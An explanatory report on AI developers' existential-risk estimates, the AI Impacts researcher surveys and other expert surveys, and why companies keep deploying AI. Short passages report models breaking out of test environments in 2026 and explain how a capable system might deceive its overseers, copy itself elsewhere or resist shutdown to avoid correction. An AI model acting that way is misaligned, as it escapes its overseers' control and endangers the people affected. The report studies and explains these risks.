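# Existential-risk beliefs among AI developers and the pace of AI deployment

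## The question and the terms it uses

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed in his job, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both posts and noted that the companies are developing AI at full speed while asking governments to regulate them.

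Many other builders of advanced AI have said similar things, and their companies keep releasing stronger systems. People usually ask why they don't stop, which combines three questions: what the developers believe, how their companies behave, and whether the two conflict. Surveys, public statements and staff testimony are evidence of belief, and release dates and pauses are evidence of behaviour. Neither kind of evidence settles whether there is a conflict, because that depends on what the developers think would happen if their companies stopped. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if her company continues and 15% if it stops and leaves the field to others. Both estimates may be wrong, but continuing to work there is consistent with them.

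A few executives decide when a company releases a model, and they may not share their engineers' beliefs. If the engineers are frightened but the executives are not, the company could also release a new model every month without anyone acting against their own estimate of the risk. Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, says that senior staff tend to be more worried than others, which would narrow the gap between engineers' beliefs and company decisions if it holds across companies.

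### What counts as a catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. Extinction is the stricter condition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 failure-mode analysis, defines it biologically, as the death of every member of the species. A disaster that killed billions would not meet that definition, and neither would the collapse of civilisation, since something else would still have to kill the survivors. Existential catastrophe also includes loss of control because a surviving humanity that could never again change its own course would have lost most of what people fear losing.

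A forecaster may be more confident that people will lose control of AI than that most people will die as a result. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. He said only that most people could die as a result. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) includes both statements.

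Surveys usually combine extinction and disempowerment in one question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Severe disempowerment here means a lasting loss of human control that is as grave as extinction, though people may survive it. One respondent may enter 10% with extinction in mind, while another enters 10% thinking of people living under machines they cannot overrule, and the results don't distinguish the two answers. A headline that reports such a figure as "the chance of extinction" therefore leaves out disempowerment.

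P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term goes back at least to a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, and newspapers picked it up in 2023 after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. A p(doom) is a judgement expressed as a number. It can't be calculated from past cases, as an insurer calculates the risk of a house fire, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Axios observes that inside an AI laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent.

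### Why one "10%" differs from another

Hubinger's figure, more than 10%, is for AI killing all humans within the next decade. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 272 experts, reports similar probabilities, but for harm far short of extinction and over five years. The experts gave at least a 10% probability of "catastrophic harm" in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk. The examples of such harm were more than a million deaths, roughly one in eight thousand people alive, or a loss of more than $100 billion, which requires no deaths at all. These probabilities assumed that business continued as usual. When the experts assumed pragmatic mitigations instead, the study named five areas that stayed above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the centralisation of power. Hubinger's short post does not specify which precautions he assumes.

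The time span of an estimate can matter as much as the outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, puts the chance of extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* If, purely for illustration, the risk is the same in every decade, a 10% risk per decade compounds to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over thirty years, while a 10% risk over thirty years is only about 3.5% per decade. On that assumption, Hubinger's "more than 10%" would be the graver estimate, even though Hinton's range goes up to 20%.

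One person can give different probabilities for different outcomes. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10 to 20%, the figure in the headline of Fortune's *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’* (2023). He put the chance of a broader outcome, that humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of building powerful AI, at about 50%. People who compile lists of p(doom) with one number per person have to choose which estimate to include, and they often don't explain how they chose.

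### Median and mean

Survey reports give either a median or a mean, and on this subject the two diverge widely. Take five invented answers: 0, 1, 5, 10 and 80%. The median is the middle one, 5%, with two people below it and two above. The mean is the total divided by the number of people:

(0 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 80) / 5 = 96 / 5 = 19.2%

One person's answer accounts for 80 of the 96 points. If that person had answered 20%, the mean would fall to 7.2% and the median would not change. Real answers are skewed in the same way, because nobody can answer below zero and a minority give very high answers. For one wording of the question, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

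The median and the mean are both honest summaries. The median gives the middle respondent's estimate but doesn't show how alarmed the alarmed minority is. The mean reflects that minority's answers, but it may match almost nobody's view (in the invented group, no one is within nine points of it). Because people answer in round numbers, the median can also jump from 5% to 10% when fairly few of them change their minds.

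### Who builds, who answers, and what counts as release

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the main examples. A published AI researcher is someone with a recent paper at a leading AI venue. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of the survey that Grace and colleagues describe wrote to every author they could find from five large conferences and one journal, around 20,000 people. Most of them do not work for a frontier developer.

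The gap may be growing. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the latest round of the survey, gives the survey organisers' view that it probably under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where the survey gets its addresses. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people who answer, speak or get quoted differ from those who don't. It can also run in the other direction, since a terrified employee is more quotable than one who is bored by the topic. A framing effect, by contrast, occurs when the same people would answer differently if the question were worded differently.

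Deployment means making a model available to users, whether the public, selected customers or the company's own staff. The definition includes internal use because the worried developers' stated fears extend to it. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces a passage Hubinger added to his reply, in which he says he thinks the risk from present models is low and that his concern is superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. That research happens inside the company, so it could continue even if a developer cancelled every public launch.

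A pause is a deliberate halt, large or small, to training, testing or release, by one company or several together. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards, PBS reported. Halting some tests counts as a pause, though it need not delay any product.

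### How control could slip, and how the worry reached the companies

Hubinger and Christiano are concerned with people losing control of AI, rather than using it to build weapons. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. This is difficult to achieve through training because, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In a weak system, engineers notice the mismatch and correct it. A more capable system may be able to predict the correction, and since being corrected would interfere with almost any goal it has, it could further that goal by deceiving its overseers, copying itself elsewhere or resisting shutdown. Recursive self-improvement would shorten the time people have to notice. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how this could lead to extinction. He argues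 that human bodies are made of usable resources and depend on many more, so a system could destroy humanity by taking what it needs, without any hostility. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route, in which humans lose influence over one social institution after another without any system seizing control. Every step is open to dispute, but most of the argument probably depends on whether a system would really come to resist correction.

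The fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence is older than OpenAI and Anthropic, and was among the reasons for starting both. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design still better machines and would be the last invention people need to make, provided, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out, that it remained controllable. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and the LessWrong forum spread the worry to the people who would later run the industry; NDTV names the same two sources. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was answering questions about AI risk on LessWrong in 2011. Elon Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book in 2014, and early the next year Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In December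 2015 both men helped found OpenAI, at first a non-profit laboratory, to develop the technology for everyone's benefit. Anthropic followed in 2021, when OpenAI employees who were uneasy about its approach to safety left to do the work, as they saw it, more responsibly; Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* notes that Coxon's complaint closely resembles theirs. Anthropic has also warned, in a statement reprinted in *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024), that rapid progress may set off races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy systems.

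### Four ways in which belief and release could coexist

Colleagues at adjacent desks may fit different descriptions below, and one person may drift from one to another over the years.

One reading is that the belief is sincere and the developer judges building to be right. The expected benefits may seem worth the danger, or building may seem the only way to learn how to make such systems safe. Evidence for this reading would include a developer continuing at the same pace after every rival had verifiably stopped. It would also include a written comparison of risk and benefit that set a level of risk at which the company would halt, and a halt when it reached that level. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduces the risk.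 Whether he leaves if he ever stops believing this would be another test. Even a sincere and careful judgement of this kind leaves an externality, meaning that the risk also falls on people who took no part in the decision.

*The belief is sincere, but competition overrides it.* In this race dynamic, each developer moves faster than it would like because it expects rivals to do so. Coxon, quoted in Hindustan Times, describes Anthropic this way, saying its staff understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first". Evidence for this explanation would be developers speeding up releases after a rival's release, actually slowing down once rivals made binding commitments to do so, and lobbying for rules that would constrain them as much as anyone else. Evidence against it would be a developer turning down a credible joint pause, or stopping alone and finding that it could bear the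 consequences. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies could do the latter; SMARTmania reports him saying that they overestimate how far this is purely a coordination problem. The common argument "somebody will build it, so it had better be us" falls between competition and conviction. Which one it is closer to depends on what the speaker would do if nobody else were going to build it.

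*The belief is sincere, but it does not guide action.* People can accept an estimate of the risk without ever reasoning from it. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book predicting human extinction from superintelligence, criticizes people who trade p(doom) figures at parties as though they were part of a science fiction story. Coxon makes the milder claim that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed what is at stake. If this is right, estimates should change without affecting anything else. A researcher might go from 5% to 20% and keep the same projects, the same position on the next release and the same retirement plans. Records of release decisions should show no sign of the estimate. From outside, this looks much like conviction, since the work continues in both cases. The main visible difference is whether the person can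 say what would make them stop.

*The belief is not sincere.* Critics hold that Anthropic and OpenAI talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them as incumbents. If so, warnings should cluster around share sales and legislative votes, private messages should be calmer than public ones, and people should drop the claim once they no longer profit from it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested. That makes a financial motive harder to attribute to him, but it is little evidence about executives who kept their shares. He also reports that senior people sound sensible in the press and frightened in private, the opposite of what the critics' view implies. If internal documents confirmed this, they would still show a kind of insincerity, because those people would be understating their fear in public.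 When the charge of marketing came up, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told people to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

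## Surveys of published AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The longest record of what AI researchers believe about existential catastrophe is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. AI Impacts has run four waves with nearly identical questions. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people answered in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. AI Impacts published the results of the latest wave in September 2026.

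In each of the first three waves, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Grace and colleagues report that the median chance of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

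Over the same period, researchers came to expect advanced AI much sooner. AI Impacts asks when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and two open letters about the dangers of AI drew wide attention. Researchers' fear of the technology fell slightly that year on the measure discussed earlier.

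### Who received an invitation, and who replied

For the 2016 and 2022 waves, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2022 it contacted a random half of them, because another survey team was using the other half. In 2023 it added three conferences and a journal. It found email addresses for 20,066 people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people with working addresses, 15% replied, compared with 17% in 2022. Researchers from the added venues gave much the same answers as those from NeurIPS and ICML, so the added venues probably don't explain the changes between 2022 and 2023.

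A 15% response rate is unremarkable for a survey of this kind. Grace cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but about 10% could be expected when more than 20,000 people were invited. The rate matters less than whether the people who reply think differently from those who don't. AI Impacts tried to prevent such a difference by describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and by paying people. In a pilot for the 2023 wave, it offered $50 to one group (5% of the addresses) and nothing to another of the same size. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everybody $50 for the questionnaire, which took a median of 16 minutes.

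Grace and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Women were about two-thirds as common among those who replied as among those who had not. They tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only around a tenth of either group, so their underrepresentation can't have changed the totals much. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, at 84% of the base rate. This group gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment than others, so correcting for this difference alone would slightly raise the survey's estimates of those risks.

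In the 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts considers a pessimistic case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people in the sample, and another 5%, the least worried of those who remained, skipped the extinction question. The median answer to that question would still be 5%.

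### Four wordings and four shares

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked about catastrophe in four ways. It asked every respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each respondent later received one of three direct questions about extinction or severe disempowerment. Asking only one kept the questionnaire short, and choosing it at random made the groups comparable, so any difference between their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording.

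| What respondents gave a probability for (2023) | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run impact "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| "future AI advances causing" extinction or severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances causing it "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

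The means are higher than the medians. The mean was 9% for the five-outcome question and 16.2% for the general wording ("future AI advances causing").

The four figures in the last column are answers to four different questions, so the range people often quote, 38% to 51%, is not a margin of error. The hundred-year limit lowers the answers, as expected, because it excludes any later catastrophe.

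The figure for loss of control is harder to explain. More people gave at least 10% when asked about extinction from loss of control than when asked about extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the first can't be more probable than the second, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction (people could also use it to make a weapon, for example). Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent was inconsistent, and the gap of four percentage points is small enough, with groups of this size, that chance may account for it. A framing effect is also plausible. The loss-of-control question supplies a mechanism that respondents to the general question have to think of themselves, and people tend to find an event more likely when they can picture how it would happen.

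The five-outcome question produced the lowest share, even though it assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should if anything raise the estimate. The format is probably responsible. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which left less for the last one, and those who feared a lasting loss of human control but not extinction may have counted that under "on balance bad".

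Many respondents to the same five-outcome question were both hopeful and worried. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these net optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Optimists who did so made up about 33% of the whole sample. In total, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so more than half of that 58% were net optimists. Similarly, 59% of net pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

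This is consistent with a developer sincerely believing in the danger and judging that building AI is worth the risk, but it doesn't confirm it, because respondents only said which outcomes they thought more likely. Nobody asked them whether a large chance of a very good future would justify a small chance of extinction, and a person could think good outcomes more likely than bad ones and still find the risk indefensible.

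### A higher median in 2024

For the latest wave, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, about 10%. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

On the generally worded question, the median probability rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three direct questions combined, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

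The median doubled in fourteen months, but researchers did not become twice as worried. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general wording already answered 10% or more, so a rise of a few percentage points in that share was enough to move the median from one round number to the next. Across the three direct questions of 2023, weighted by number of respondents, the share was also about 47%, compared with 51% in 2024. The mean on the general wording rose by roughly two percentage points.

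Some of that increase may come from a change in whose answers were counted. The response rate fell by a third, and AI Impacts excluded nearly a quarter of the people who replied, whereas in 2023 it counted everyone who had answered a question. But the increase is consistent with the timing forecasts. The year by which respondents saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved earlier again, from 2047 to 2042.

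The answers were also about 21 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they predate the incidents of summer 2026, in which models broke out of test environments, and the public warnings that followed. A reader who sees the figures in the same week as Coxon's resignation could easily mistake them for a reaction to it.

These researchers also worry about risks other than extinction. Asked in 2024 which of eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, 83% chose the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 77% chose the manipulation of public opinion. The two scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals got 46% and 43%. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A person can, without contradiction, give a catastrophe a 10% chance and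 worry mostly about something that is already happening.

### Does the belief make people want to slow down?

In 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts also asked respondents what speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them "feel most optimistic for humanity's future". In 2024, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Views on pace were thus split almost evenly in a population where half see at least a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment.

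In 2023, 39% wanted faster progress, 27% the current speed and 35% slower progress. Surprisingly, the share who wanted slower progress then stayed the same while the median estimate of the risk rose from 5% to 10%. Opinions within that group hardened, as the share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9% and the share choosing "somewhat slower" must have fallen by about as much.

Respondents were instructed to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally", so they had no reason to fear that a careful developer would fall behind a reckless one, or a democracy behind a dictatorship. A frontier developer may say that it would gladly slow down if everyone else did. About a third of the researchers still preferred to go faster under the assumption that everyone would change speed together, so competition can't be the reason for their preference.

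How many of them are worried about extinction is another matter. Grace and colleagues, in their results for 2023, give the answers on risk and the answers on pace as separate totals and do not break one down by the other. Portfolio's figures for 2024 are separate totals as well. They do set some limits. Suppose that every one of the 34% who wanted slower progress in 2024 also gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Since 51% gave at least 10%, there would still be 17% who saw that much risk and did not ask for a slower pace. This is the minimum, and it amounts to a third of the worried group. (Random subsets of the sample answered the questions, so the calculation treats each subset as representative of the whole.)

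At the other extreme, the totals would be consistent with no worried respondent wanting to slow down. That seems very unlikely, but only a cross-tabulation can show where the true figure lies between a third and the whole of the worried group. It would be easy to make one for 2023, because the anonymised answers are public and everyone who was asked about pace had also answered the question about the five long-run outcomes. It would show directly whether a researcher who moves from 1% to 20% is any more likely to want AI to slow down.

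A person can see a serious risk and still prefer the present speed without contradiction. The question about pace covers five years, and in 2024 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within eighteen years. Someone who expects the danger to arrive in the 2040s may want fast progress until then, to benefit medicine or their own research, and caution later. Others may think speed isn't the right thing to change. Support for more AI safety research is much broader than support for slowing down, and it has grown in every wave, from 49% of respondents in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024.

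Another set of answers is consistent with the idea that belief doesn't guide action. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about Stuart Russell's warning that people will get exactly what they ask for. More than half of the respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and more than half thought it harder than other problems in AI. However, they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. They may have judged that it was too early to make progress, but their answers would also fit people who accept the argument and carry on with their existing work.

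Respondents to the question about pace said which speed would make them feel most optimistic, which does not directly show which laws or agreements they would support. Opinion may also have changed since December 2024. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

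### Objections to the method

Critics of the series object to who replies, to how AI Impacts words its questions, and to the idea that AI researchers can forecast at all. Grace responds to most of these objections in a long FAQ.

**Non-response.** People who fear AI may be keener to fill in a questionnaire about its future. Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably over-represented, but thinks there are too few of them to affect the results. In 2023 only about 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Her best evidence is that the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5% even among respondents who had thought about the subject a little or very little. This matches the median for all respondents, so the most engaged ones can't have produced it.

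This reply is convincing, but it doesn't cover researchers who decline because they think the whole subject is nonsense. Grace knows of a few, and in 2024 she gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Twelve did, and two of them included among their reasons that they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people are too few to tell how common that attitude is. Grace thinks it could account for about a tenth of non-respondents but considers even that unlikely.

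In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%. That is nearly 1,600 people, or about one in twelve of those whose addresses worked, which is enough to show that some people who work in AI are worried. Concluding that most AI researchers are worried requires assuming that the 85% who did not reply resemble those who did. Checks on gender, region and prior interest make this assumption reasonable but do not prove it.

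The median among people who had hardly thought about the question is also hard to interpret, because a respondent who wrote 5% may believe that figure or may have just picked a small round number. An estimate formed while filling in a survey is unlikely to affect what someone works on. Researchers who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, which are probably a better guide to firmly held beliefs.

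Naming extinction in a survey question may suggest the idea to respondents, and asking for a percentage may push them towards whole numbers when they mean something much smaller. Ezra Karger and colleagues found an example of this among college-educated members of the public. They told some people the odds of a few rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Those people's estimates of extinction risk from AI were almost a million times lower than the estimates of people who answered in the ordinary way.

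Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or far more, and it would be odd if all of them meant a tiny number. She adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has turned up only once, and that if it were general, researchers who think harder about AI risk should give lower estimates, but their estimates are slightly higher. This last argument is weaker than the others, because people who find the danger credible are more likely to keep thinking about it, so their higher estimates may have come first. Giving the lightning example to a random half of the AI researchers would settle the question, and AI Impacts already has the means to do this.

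Half of the respondents in 2023 answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw the word "extinction". AI Impacts also tested its questions beforehand by having people read them aloud and explain how they understood them.

The worst inconsistencies in the series concern timing. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every *task* better than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of machines being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap, and a similar one appeared in 2024, between 2042 and 2098. Answers also varied with the form of the question. Respondents asked to name the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those asked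 for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away.

The answers about catastrophe are steadier. Four wordings in 2023 all produced medians of 5% or 10%, and the median for the long-run outcomes question had stayed at 5% for seven years. But the four wordings differ little compared with those in the lightning experiment, so their agreement shows only that small changes in wording make little difference. Based on respondents' open-ended answers, Grace also suspects that extinction itself may account for only a small share of the probability.

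Experts in a subject are often poor at predicting its future, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Their respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far off. The expected date of high-level machine intelligence also shifted by thirteen years within fourteen months, which is another reason to doubt the forecasts. Grace and colleagues respond that the average of many bad guesses can be fairly good, and that policy relies on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down.

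Doubts about the accuracy of researchers' forecasts matter less than they seem to for the question of why developers who fear AI continue to build it. If researchers put the risk at 10% and the true risk is a thousand times smaller, their forecast is bad, but they still believe it, and one can still ask whether they act on that belief. Framing effects are a more serious problem, because if the wording of a question changes the answers, the answers may not reflect beliefs at all.

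Some critics also point to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support work on AI risk. Grace says that she has little reason to please anyone because funding for such work has been easy to find, and that much of the survey's funding went to respondents to reduce bias. The published questions and data are a better safeguard than her assurance because sceptics can check them.

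### Too few people from the frontier developers

The beliefs of the researchers who train the most capable models matter most here, but the sample probably has too few of them, as "Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" (2024) acknowledges. An engineer who spent three years training a large model at OpenAI and published nothing during that time would not have been invited.

Even among researchers who are invited to take a survey, those who work for companies are less likely to answer. Grace and colleagues compared people who replied in 2023 with people who did not, and found that the biggest difference was where they worked. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not. Industry is much wider than the frontier developers, and includes people who build recommendation systems or software for factories.

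The surveys left out people who don't publish, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. In 2023 researchers in industry and in universities both gave a median risk estimate of at least 5%, so there is no sign that industry as a whole is unconcerned. Staff at frontier labs might be more worried than other researchers, since they see the newest systems first and some of them joined because of the danger. They might also be less worried, because people who find the work alarming can turn it down or leave. AI Impacts could adjust for industry researchers who didn't reply by giving more weight to those who did, but it can't do this for people who don't publish, because it never contacted them.

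## Surveys that ask differently or ask other people

When AI Impacts asked published AI researchers for the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, the medians were 5% and 10%. Other surveys of experts have produced figures from 0.1% to 62%. Some of those figures come from people with other jobs and training, and others from people similar to AI Impacts' respondents who were asked a different question.

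### What researchers worry about most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" It emailed 99,516 people, chosen at random from a list of 165,226 who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which answered this question. They read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

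Only 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk. Malicious use was the most common category (10.6%), followed by careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and lost jobs (7.1%). The 3.4% depends partly on how the answers were sorted, because "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories, and an answer about permanently losing human control could have gone into either. If no answer was counted twice, the three categories add up to 8.4%, which is still a small minority but more than double the figure that the press and the UCL team usually quote.

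A share this low is compatible with a median probability of 5% or 10%, because the open question records only what each person puts first. If all 3,718 people had given existential catastrophe a 10% chance but worried slightly more about something else, UCL would have recorded 0% for existential risk and AI Impacts would have recorded a median of 10%. Conversely, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% may still name it first, because nothing else on their list would be as bad.

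In the commentary *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers that the survey suggests they are not. This goes further than the survey question allows, since a person can be concerned about several things at once. But the result is some evidence of low concern, because extinction would be so much worse than a flood of fake videos that one would expect people who had really taken in a 10% chance of it to mention it. Perhaps many researchers hold such an estimate but it doesn't guide what they think about from day to day, or perhaps UCL's respondents thought extinction very unlikely. UCL did not ask them for a probability, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

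O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term they left undefined, is inevitable. About half of the respondents agreed and a quarter disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed) and much more likely to want AI development to go as fast as possible. Since only 5% named either worry, they need not be the same people who wanted speed. Both groups may simply expect AI to become very powerful, which gives people more to hope for as well as more to fear.

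The UCL and AI Impacts teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts treats researchers as though building AI gave them special insight into its future, and that asking for a probability hides how varied and uncertain their views are. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replies that her 2023 survey had a 15% response rate, compared with 4% for UCL's, and that the UCL team does not seem to report any effort to reduce or measure the bias this could cause. UCL gives its rate as 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire rather than the 4,260 whose answers it used. UCL also did not pay participants, so it probably relied more on people who already had something to say about AI. It is hard to guess whether those people are more or less worried than their colleagues.

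The UCL respondents were optimistic overall, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9% saying that the risks are greater. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 1,013 AI experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, although both groups wanted more regulation. Pew asked how positive people felt about AI's effects on various parts of society, so its result doesn't directly measure beliefs about extinction. A study by Luye Bao and colleagues is more relevant here. O'Donovan and colleagues report that it sorted 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and how much benefit each saw in AI. The largest group, 41%, saw a lot of both, and so had a reason to build AI despite believing it was dangerous. Among the public, 21% saw a lot of both.

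### Familiarity and concern

Some researchers may be calm about AI because they have never heard the arguments for worrying. Severin Field looked for signs of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety research and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk.

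In total, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. The two figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both. Answers to agree-or-disagree questions are easy to misread, because someone can think a risk is exaggerated and still think it deserves attention, and neither answer shows whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 10%.

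Many respondents did not know the ideas. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the term. It describes the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. People who knew the idea better were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity statistically accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. The contrast was larger for scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

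Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But the correlation would look the same if concern came first and led people to read about safety. The make-up of the sample could also explain it. Field found most of his safety researchers through the Cambridge fellowship that funded his study. There were fewer than a dozen of them, but they knew the safety literature best. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics. Because they were at the far end of both scales, these few people could account for much of such a weak correlation, even if reading about safety had no effect on anyone else.

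One part of Field's study could have shown cause and effect. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, which included a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. He then presented the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 per reading, so only a large effect would have been detectable. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes also tells us little about the effect of knowing a subject for years. In the AI Impacts data, respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, which is another reason to doubt that familiarity raises concern.

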